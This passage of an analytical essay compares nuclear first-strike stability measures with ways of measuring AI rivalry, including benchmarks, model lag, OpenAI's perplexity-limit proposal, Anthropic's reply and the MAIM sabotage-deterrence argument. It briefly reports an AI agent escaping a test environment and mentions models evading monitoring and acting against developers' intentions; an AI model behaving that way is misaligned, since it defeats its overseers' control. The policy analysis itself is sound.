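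According to American intelligence, China has loaded missiles into about a third of the desert silos. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) compares this with a November 2025 paper in which the Chinese government promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires and never to use them first. The Notebook team found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though it could have missed such activity. The team assumes that each missile in these silos carries one warhead, and it attributes MIRVs only to the DF-5B (up to five warheads) and the mobile DF-41 (up to three).

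These desert fields are close to what the Scowcroft Commission wanted for the United States, with many targets and little of value in each. An attacker who didn't know which silos were full would need 640 warheads to aim two at each. If 100 of the silos held one warhead apiece, the attack would destroy about 96 of those warheads. But the Pentagon believes China also intends to launch on warning, which would risk a launch on a false alarm. The Notebook team is less sure and thinks China may only want to be able to disperse and launch quickly in a crisis.

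Warheads per aimpoint is a measure for two countries, and with three the ratio depends on who might fight whom. The United States has 4.2 deployed missile warheads for each Russian ICBM. If American planners also have to cover China's 475 ICBM launchers, they have only 1.7 for each target. But if the United States added 640 warheads just to cover the new Chinese desert silos, its ratio against Russia would rise to 6.2, because Russian planners could not assume that those warheads would be used only against China.

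Adding China's roughly 400 ICBM warheads to Russia's likewise raises the number per American ICBM from 2.2 to 3.3. That assumes the two countries attack together and that China has had time to prepare, since it normally keeps most of its warheads in storage.

A third country can also make a first strike less attractive. Suppose three countries each have 1,000 warheads on ten-warhead missiles, and one attacks another, using 200 warheads to destroy 960. The attacker then has 800 warheads to its victim's 40, but the third country still has 1,000. If all three had single-warhead missiles, a full attack would leave the attacker with none and the third country with 1,000. This protection disappears if the third country is the attacker's ally.

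Numerical parity is harder to achieve among three countries than forces that can survive a first strike. If the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on as many as the United States and China together, both can be satisfied only if China has none. All three could have survivable forces, because hiding one country's submarines does not make another's easier to find.

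On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China, with a little over 600 warheads, has less reason to accept limits than the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each. A ban on MIRVed land missiles would require less of China than an equal ceiling at China's present level would require of the other two. It would affect about 40 Chinese missiles and no American ones. Russia would have to give up about 240 missiles, three quarters of its ICBM force, or reduce them to one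 warhead each.

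## Do calculated first-strike incentives predict what leaders do?

These ratios describe what a government could destroy by firing first. They don't establish that its leaders would act on the advantage, and we can't test this directly because no nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons. Critics doubt that leaders would follow the calculations, some because they think a frightened leader would ignore them and others because they think a sensible leader would disregard them.

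### Leaders who believe war is coming

In the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) tried to model the decision itself, beginning with nine short scenarios in which somebody launches a large nuclear attack first. In one, a leader who has always considered a first strike suicidal becomes convinced that the enemy is about to launch, and decides that going first is the country's only chance of survival, however small. In another, a submarine commander hears that his country is under attack, loses contact with his superiors and fires without authorization, although the enemy has made only a limited strike. Only one of the nine scenarios is a calculated strike from strength, set in an imagined future in which both sides have vulnerable defenses in space.

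Most of the leaders in these stories act out of desperation. Davis thought the most dangerous beliefs were that total war was inevitable and imminent, that the enemy would almost certainly strike first, and that going second would be much worse. He found a historical parallel in the records of Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. A paper for the imperial conference of September 6, 1941, predicted a long war and called it "well-nigh impossible" to expect an American surrender. Some Japanese leaders still believed that war was coming and that Japan had to start it soon. The parallel is imperfect, since the United States could not have destroyed Japan's cities within hours, but it shows a government knowingly attacking a much stronger country.

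Davis then turned these ideas into rules for a computer. RAND already had a war game in which programs called Ivans and Sams represented different kinds of Soviet and American leaders. A single Sam had about 15,000 lines of code, most of them for assessing the situation. The table gives some of Davis's rules for a mainstream leader who is already at war but not yet desperate.

| How much going first helps the country survive | Likelihood of an enemy first strike | Retaliation lost by waiting | Decision |
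|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very high | Very high | Launch under attack |
| Low | High or very high | High or very high | Launch under attack |
| Mixed | Very high | High or very high | Strike first |
| High or very high | Very high | Any | Strike first |

Under these rules, a leader who thinks going first would do little for the country's survival never strikes first, even when almost certain of an attack. That judgment depends on both sides' forces and on the leader's state of mind. Suppose the worst-case result of a first strike is very bad, the expected result is mixed and the best case is very good. Under Davis's rules, a cautious leader rates this prospect as mixed, while an optimist rates it as good. Davis expected that a desperate leader might start to dwell on the best case. That leader could then move down the table even if the weapons stayed the same.

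Davis also offered a test of when a first strike would be rational. The value of going first, multiplied by the probability that the enemy will otherwise strike, must exceed the value of avoiding nuclear war, multiplied by the probability that the enemy will not strike. If avoiding war is worth 20 times as much as going first in one, the leader should strike only when more than 95 percent sure of an attack.

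A leader who regards war as certain passes this test if going first has any value, and would also strike first at any RAND cost ratio below 1. If going first brings no advantage, as with Canavan's single-warhead missiles, even that leader has no reason to strike first. This is a strong argument for eliminating the advantage entirely, though doing so would restrain such a leader only if they believed the calculation.

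Davis therefore still wanted weapons and command systems that could survive an attack, so that the dangerous beliefs would at least be false. He also warned that a government whose peacetime plans require killing the enemy's leaders or destroying mobile missiles may conclude in a crisis that it has to strike first, because both tasks are easier in a first strike. Briefings can have a similar effect. In one hypothetical chart, going first rather than second makes a 40 percent difference to the damage done to a class of enemy targets. When Davis redrew the comparison to show deaths in the leader's own country, both options were catastrophic.

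Davis was less interested in the number of warheads on each missile. He thought that Midgetman's effect on stability would depend on whether it could survive an attack, and that MIRVed submarine missiles were good for stability because they could survive one. He accepted that de-MIRVing might reduce the military incentive to strike first but considered it unobtainable, though Bush and Yeltsin agreed to it for land missiles three years later.

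Davis acknowledged that nobody can validate such a model against real nuclear decisions. The scenarios show how a first strike could come about. Most of them involve desperation, but that is not evidence that most real first strikes would. His work is more useful for identifying what the index leaves out, especially the leader's estimate of whether war is coming.

### Does the ratio matter if some retaliation survives?

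In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, the political scientist Jervis defended a policy of assured destruction. Its supporters held that the United States needed only to be certain it could destroy the enemy's cities after absorbing a first strike. Once both sides could do this, they argued, military superiority no longer ensured victory, and fear of devastation made deterrence relatively easy.

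Others put the damage needed to deter an attack very low. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought any leader would recognize in advance that losing even one city to a hydrogen bomb would be a "catastrophic blunder" (Boyd 2016). The theorist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, concluded that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if no state can be confident of disarming another. By this standard, even the earlier example of two forces with 100 ten-warhead missiles each is fairly safe. The attacker ends up with 800 warheads to the defender's 40, but those 40 could still destroy the attacker's largest cities.

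Jervis's argument is a convincing reason not to start a war in peacetime, but it is weaker when a leader thinks war is about to start anyway. *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser 1986) gives a hypothetical case in which the United States loses 50 million people if it strikes first and 100 million if the Soviets do. No government would accept either loss for a political goal. But a president who was sure that the Soviets were about to attack might strike first to save 50 million lives. Jervis's argument therefore holds if leaders still believe they can avoid war, or if striking first would save few lives, which was Davis's view of the forces of 1989.

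A different reply is that governments and their allies act on perceived advantages whether or not those advantages would matter in a war. In his posture statement for 1978, Donald Rumsfeld warned that the Soviets might gain "peacetime and crisis leverage" from the changing balance. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission argued that the United States needed a larger force, a different mix of forces, or both to face Russia and China, and listed reassuring allies among that force's purposes.

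Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, dispute the claim that nuclear superiority helps a country get its way. They argue mainly against the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who defended nuclear superiority in a 2018 book. They examine four confrontations that advocates of superiority cite: the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. They conclude that the responsible leaders found superiority irrelevant at best and "a source of dangerous pressure at worst".

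The second half of that conclusion supports the people who measure first-strike incentives. An advantage can be useless for extracting concessions and still frighten the other side into firing early. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, similarly acknowledged that an adversary who feared an American first strike might act rashly.

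Preble and Ruiz also object to treating crises as interchangeable data for general laws, because so much depends on particular people and accidents. That is a fair criticism of Kroenig's side, but it also makes it hard to draw a general law of irrelevance from four cases.

### The case against stability as a goal

Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, rejects both the arithmetic of first-strike incentives and the Cold War doctrine that deterrence is stable when both societies are open to nuclear retaliation. Under that doctrine, missile defenses counted as destabilizing, as did weapons accurate and powerful enough to destroy enemy forces on the ground. Its premise was that sensible leaders in Washington and Moscow would consider only national survival worth the risk of nuclear war.

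Payne considers this assumption parochial even for the Cold War, and worse now that the United States faces several opponents with different views of the world. Some may threaten limited nuclear use to help them take territory or overturn the existing order, and Payne thinks deterring them may require some of the weapons the old doctrine ruled out. American policy began to move away from the doctrine in the mid-1970s. By the mid-1980s officials had openly discarded the threat to destroy Soviet society, which they considered immoral and not credible enough.

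This problem affects some measures more than others. Kent's index is vulnerable because it uses the same weight for both governments' desire to harm the enemy and is based on the assumption that each wants to minimize the resulting cost. The exchange ratio requires no assumptions about Soviet values, since a ten-warhead missile is a rewarding target for anyone who wants to destroy warheads. But using that ratio to infer how likely an attack is requires assumptions about what the attacker wants.

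There is also good evidence that governments used "stability" to suit themselves. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the two superpowers used competing ideas of stability to advance their own arms control agendas. Davis, who wanted more stability, made the same complaint. Washington criticized Soviet mobile missiles and Moscow criticized the submarine-launched Trident II, although mobile missiles and submarines are both hard to destroy.

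However, the idea that the Soviets reasoned differently had a poor record. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B reviewed American intelligence on Soviet forces. Its conclusions influenced later official estimates, which held that Moscow rejected American ideas of stability and aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Podvig found little support for this in Soviet archives. American intelligence predicted in the early 1980s that the Soviets would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, but Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. The Soviets also developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but did not deploy it on the missiles of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Payne is right that a government shouldn't assume its opponent thinks the way it does, but assuming the opponent is more aggressive can be just as wrong.

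Advocates of counterforce also argue that if deterrence fails, a country that can destroy enemy weapons before their launch may save many of its own people. But this ability reduces crisis stability, as the RAND index showed. In Glasser's example, the 50 million lives that the United States could save by striking first are both the benefit of its counterforce weapons and its incentive to do so. Some counterforce weapons might also save lives in retaliation, but only if the enemy had held back some of its missiles.

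Stability also conflicts with protecting European allies by threatening escalation. Davis took this conflict, which he called the "Devil's Dilemma," seriously but concluded that it was exaggerated. He thought American willingness to strike the Soviet homeland at all was the deterrent, and that a small attack on air bases or power grids would show this willingness just as effectively as an attack on silos. The United States could therefore, he reasoned, protect its allies without threatening most of the Soviet missile force.

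### The window of vulnerability

The best-known prediction based on these measures concerned the early 1980s. In the late 1970s, American analysts commonly assumed that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of their 1,400. Many feared a "window of vulnerability" that would last until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s. They worried that the Soviets might attack during those years, or at least take more risks elsewhere in the belief that the United States would back down.

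Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to provide the first-strike advantage that American analysts had calculated, and Soviet planners knew this. The fact that the Soviets did not attack therefore doesn't show that leaders ignore such an advantage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) pointed out that no Soviet authority supported the window thesis, and that Soviet writers assessed a broad "correlation of forces" rather than the nuclear balance alone.

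The Soviets were also more exposed than Americans realized. Podvig reports that American analysts thought Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. In 1985 the strongest silos could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. The Soviets put considerable effort into mobile missiles, early warning and electronics that would work after an attack, which suggests they were preparing to retaliate.

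Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War are consistent with this account. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, compared such interviews with declassified American intelligence estimates. A related study for the Pentagon found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike, according to History News Network. An anecdote in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) illustrates Jervis's point that the scale of the destruction can outweigh any calculation of advantage. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of their industry. A general who was there remembered that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked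 to press a button, and wanted the defense minister's assurance that this was only an exercise.

Fear did not always calm Soviet leaders, though. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* describes a speech in which the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, said that its "main objective" from 1981 was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. In the fall of 1983, warnings about the risk of war from NATO exercises reached the Politburo, the top of the Soviet leadership. Davis worried about a similar state of mind. American missiles were becoming more accurate in the same years that relations were deteriorating, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the fear came from the nuclear forces and how much from politics.

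The mistaken American calculation also affected American behavior, helping to justify the MX, the Trident II and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative. Davis adds that in the early 1980s the United States came to depend more on launching under attack than people would have predicted a few years before, probably in part because some officials took the window too seriously. The United States may therefore have become readier to fire on warning because officials believed in a Soviet advantage that did not exist. This supports the reply to Jervis that perceived advantages matter, but it does not show that leaders will strike first to exploit them.

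### Crises in which nobody struck first

The 1950s are a harder test because the vulnerability was real. Both superpowers kept their bombers at a few exposed bases. According to Glasser, a 1954 RAND study found that a Soviet first strike could destroy 85 percent of the American bomber force. In an exercise a few years later, the Air Force alerted all its bombers without warning, and none took off in time to escape a surprise attack. Neither side struck first, although each had a strong calculated incentive to do so.

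During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had a large nuclear advantage. By Davis's account, Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was fairly high, though below 50 percent. He still did not attack, and Jervis later wrote that the outcome was closer to a compromise than to an American victory. A large calculated incentive to strike first is therefore not enough by itself to make a leader do so.

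*Prying the Bond that Ties* (Ruscoe, 2019) looked for a more general pattern in US–Soviet confrontations between 1957 and 1967. It scored each side's nuclear capabilities and examined whether changes in them moved the two countries toward or away from war. These changes were sometimes enough to alter stability, but stability could also change without them, and the study found no causal link that held under all conditions. Because the study mainly examined what happens when countries acquire more weapons, its result is stronger evidence against judging safety by the total number of weapons than against measuring which weapons could survive an attack.

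Glasser's own calculations indicated that crisis instability would increase between 1985 and 1990. Relations improved during those years, and by 1990 the Cold War was ending. The calculations concerned what might happen in a severe crisis, and none occurred, so the outcome doesn't refute them. But it does show that a worsening balance need not produce such a crisis. The political scientist John Mueller went further, arguing that nuclear weapons neither created the basic stability of the Cold War nor seriously threatened it. If he is right, the long peace is not evidence for Jervis's theory of deterrence or for the theory behind START II.

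The record is also biased. Leaders who know that their forces reward a first strike may take more care to avoid crises or end them quickly. The most dangerous balances would then produce few crises in which to observe the danger. Some of the risk may not show up in leaders' decisions. Preble and Ruiz write that in at least one of their four crises, one person's judgment was all that prevented nuclear use through a mechanism that no head of state controlled.

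Even without these biases, there have been too few crises to detect a small effect. Suppose that each serious crisis carries a 1 percent chance of a first strike with one kind of force and a 5 percent chance with another. The probability of no first strike in ten independent crises is 90 percent with the first force and 60 percent with the second, so either would probably leave a peaceful record. Davis proposed judging stability by the probability that no first strike occurs over a much longer period, such as a century. Over 50 such crises, the chance of at least one first strike would be 39 percent with the safer force and 92 percent with the other.

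## Can AI parity between rivals be measured?

Nuclear planners disagreed about how accurate missiles were, but they agreed on what a warhead was and could count launchers by satellite. AI has no equivalent unit. People compare American and Chinese AI, or one company with another, by computing power, test scores, estimates of how many months one side trails, and how much people use each side's systems. These measures can conflict, and all except computing power mostly miss models that a company has built but not released.

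### Computing power

Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a count of missile launchers. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, housed in data centers large enough to see in satellite images, and chipmakers know roughly how many chips they have sold. Outsiders can therefore make a reasonable estimate of a country's total even if its government doesn't cooperate.

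That total indicates how much AI a country could build and run, but it is a weak guide to what the country has built. A company with a quarter of its rival's chips can train an equally good model if its methods need a quarter of the computation, and satellite images cannot show how efficient those methods are. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Companies can also rent machines in other countries, so counting chips by location gives a different balance from counting them by user. Two countries with the same number of chips are also in different positions if one uses most of them to train new models and the other uses most of them to serve customers.

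### Test scores

Anyone who can use a released model can test it, so benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) are the easiest measure for outsiders to check. But they become less useful for comparing models as scores near the maximum. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a well-known exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the result.

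Two rivals who both score around 90 percent on such a test may be level or far apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, tries to solve this by combining many benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method that places models and tests on the same scale. In a common form of the theory, a model of capability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

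1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* at 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and a model one unit better scores 73 percent. If the same two models take a test four units easier, they score 98.2 and 99.3 percent. The stronger model's lead hasn't changed, but the easy test hides it. The index works backward from whichever tests each model has taken to an estimate of *C*, so it can compare models that never took the same exam.

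The result still depends on which tests are included, and a company can train its models to do well on the popular ones. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal tests. *Epoch AI*, another page in the same collection, notes that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

### How far behind is the best Chinese model?

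A lag in months is easier to grasp than a score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report had put the Chinese lag at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

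OpenAI president Greg Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which the newest models can help defenders before similar ones become widely available. A three-month lag is a rough estimate of how long that window lasts.

Other measures of the same model are less settled. On the Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 12 points before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October. Kimi cut the gap to three, as 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By December 4 the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It moved mostly because companies release models at irregular intervals, since Chinese laboratories can't have caught up and fallen back that far in six weeks. Before October, Chinese companies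 had gone more than two months without a new flagship, and people had begun to ask whether Chinese AI was finished.

The October gap also depended on a single model, Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude at 58 points, Kimi at 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. China's best model therefore trailed the best American model by three points but led OpenAI's and Google's by two.

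The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. Epoch has found that the best score on its index rises by 16.6 points a year, a figure that Ivanov cites in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At that rate, a 93-day lag amounts to a gap of about four points. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would amount to about eight.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. OpenAI has at least one internal model that, by the company's own measurements, is clearly ahead of anything it has released, and Chinese companies or the Chinese government may have unreleased models too. The real lag is longer than 93 days if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, and shorter if they are holding back less. A finished model on a company's servers is at least as hard to see from outside as a spare missile in a shed was for the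 SALT negotiators.

### Deployment

A country might have the best model but use it very little, so some comparisons measure use instead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. They also write that nobody used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, although it had caused a sensation in January 2025.

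But usage figures come from the companies, which choose what to publish and when. The two volumes above are five months apart, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. It is also unclear which country's strength the figures measure. When an American business runs a Chinese model on American chips, China gets some credit for the model, but the United States gets to use it and controls the machines. The figures also omit the uses that would matter most to a rival government, such as those by armies and intelligence agencies.

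### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure. Its proposal was meant to limit AI rather than rank countries, but a limit shared by several laboratories needs a measure they can all use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that this measure should be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

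Developers train a leading model in two main stages. During pretraining it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. During reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. Perplexity covers only pretraining. To calculate it, developers give the model *N* tokens of text it has never seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

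log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*.

A lower log-perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent.

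Pachocki chose this measure mainly because most new abilities have come from better prediction. A fall in perplexity gives some warning of unanticipated abilities, which benchmarks miss because they cover only what somebody thought to test. Pachocki expects more of these abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage, which proposes "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

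Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh on a proposal meant for negotiation, but fair so far, because the proposal does not yet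 set a specific limit.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity at OpenAI, the leading company, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A rival 93 days behind OpenAI would have trailed by about 0.006 at the old pace and would trail by 0.04 at the new one. Some of the acceleration may come from the choice of test text, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own computer code and newer models train more heavily on code. But Ivanov tested open models on code, web pages and other text and found that the choice made little difference.

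### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called perplexity an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity.

One objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reprints, set log-perplexity beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

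| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz likewise found that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from what it did after pretraining.

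Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3. If the same held for the leading companies, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect could easily be smaller, because these developers were not working under a limit and would have put more money and talent into everything else if pretraining had been capped.

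Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to manipulate, since a company could change its training in ways that raise it without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a company that adopted a new training objective was cheating.

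Even honest log-perplexity figures can mislead, because they are averages per token and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with negative log probabilities totaling 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Ivanov corrected for this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. For now, each company measures its models on its own code, and outsiders can compare only how fast the curves fall.

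Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives similar weight to monitoring and to AI's share of the research. These are sensible things to track, but a model's ability to evade monitoring is a measure of its danger to everyone, including its owner, and is very little help in judging which rival is ahead.

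### Is perplexity the new launcher count?

SALT's limits on launchers encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each launcher. A limit on pretraining alone would similarly encourage companies to improve their models after pretraining. In both cases the limit leaves out the more worrying part, though for AI this depends on Kaplan being right about reinforcement learning.

The comparison also applies to unused capacity. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit lapsed, or one company broke it, that company could catch up with the old trend very quickly. Russian critics of START II had the same worry about stored American warheads. An unused training method may be worse than a stored warhead, because a rival can steal a copy of it.

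A perplexity limit would probably restrain more than the launcher limits did. Ivanov estimates that it would block up to half of the progress, whereas warhead totals kept growing quickly under SALT I. Larsen and colleagues are less optimistic. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and that these could then build smarter systems under the same limit. MIRVs also gave rivals more reason to strike first, because they made each missile a more rewarding target. Reinforcement learning doesn't directly give a rival more reason to act first, so this objection to launcher limits doesn't apply to a perplexity limit.

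Perplexity also lacks the main advantage of launchers as a measure, which was that each side could count the other's without permission. Outsiders can learn a model's perplexity only by getting access to the model or trusting the company's figures. A treaty based on perplexity would therefore need inspectors from the start, and the United States and the Soviet Union took nearly two decades to accept them for missiles.

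### The case for counting anyway

A crude number may be more useful than a good one if it is the only one rivals can agree on. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic published its curve within two weeks. It's hard to imagine the two companies exchanging something as complicated as a full account of their research methods that quickly.

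Equal limits also give a cautious company some protection. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said this had "a real competitive cost". The company argues that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from being left behind. Governments could make the same argument to their publics, as they did for the equal ceilings of SALT II.

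A common ceiling would also allow China to catch up with the United States. The leader would have to stop at the ceiling while the follower could continue until it got there, so a three-month lag might disappear in a few months. That makes a ceiling more acceptable to Beijing than a freeze at present levels, and less acceptable to Washington. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries increasingly see having the most capable systems as vital to their security. If China did not join, its laboratories could pass the ceiling.

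Larsen and colleagues list most of the faults of a perplexity limit but still support one, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their reason is that companies could amend a first standard later. Arms control developed this way, but the first separate limit on warheads came 19 years after the first limit on launchers. AI negotiators would have to move much faster, because at the pace Cotra and Denain measured in 2026, log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

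## Would an AI rivalry reward the side that moves first?

A three-month lag between two countries' best models gives either government a reason to act early only if acting early would achieve something. A government might sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. It might race to get so far ahead that the rival can never catch up. Or it might use a lead it already has to destroy the rival's nuclear forces. A country that expects a rival to race ahead or disarm it has a motive for sabotage.

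### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known argument about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

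The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A country with sole access to it could put superhuman scientists to work on weapons and might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Those rivals could not rely on a promise to use the AI peacefully. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. This could turn a small lead into a huge one, or the developer could lose control of the result, which would endanger even its allies. Other powerful states would therefore prefer to disable the project.

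The data centers that train leading models hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all this from sabotage would take time and money that a developer in a race can't easily spare. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter a government from seeking dominance, because it would see little point in trying.

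Without rules, this arrangement could be very tense. Under the proposal, governments would therefore discuss which activities would provoke them, escalate step by step from covert interference toward open attack, and accept inspections. They would also build data centers away from cities and avoid hardening them in ways a rival could take for a bid for dominance.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before a rival's AI project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. MAIM depends on the incentive to strike first that START II was designed to remove.

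In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and gives each a rough probability, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70 percent. If China did expect this, there is a 60 percent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. The United States would then have a 60 percent chance of backing down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of working as described. They also give a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is uncomfortably high for a policy meant to keep the peace.

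### Can governments see a threshold and enforce it?

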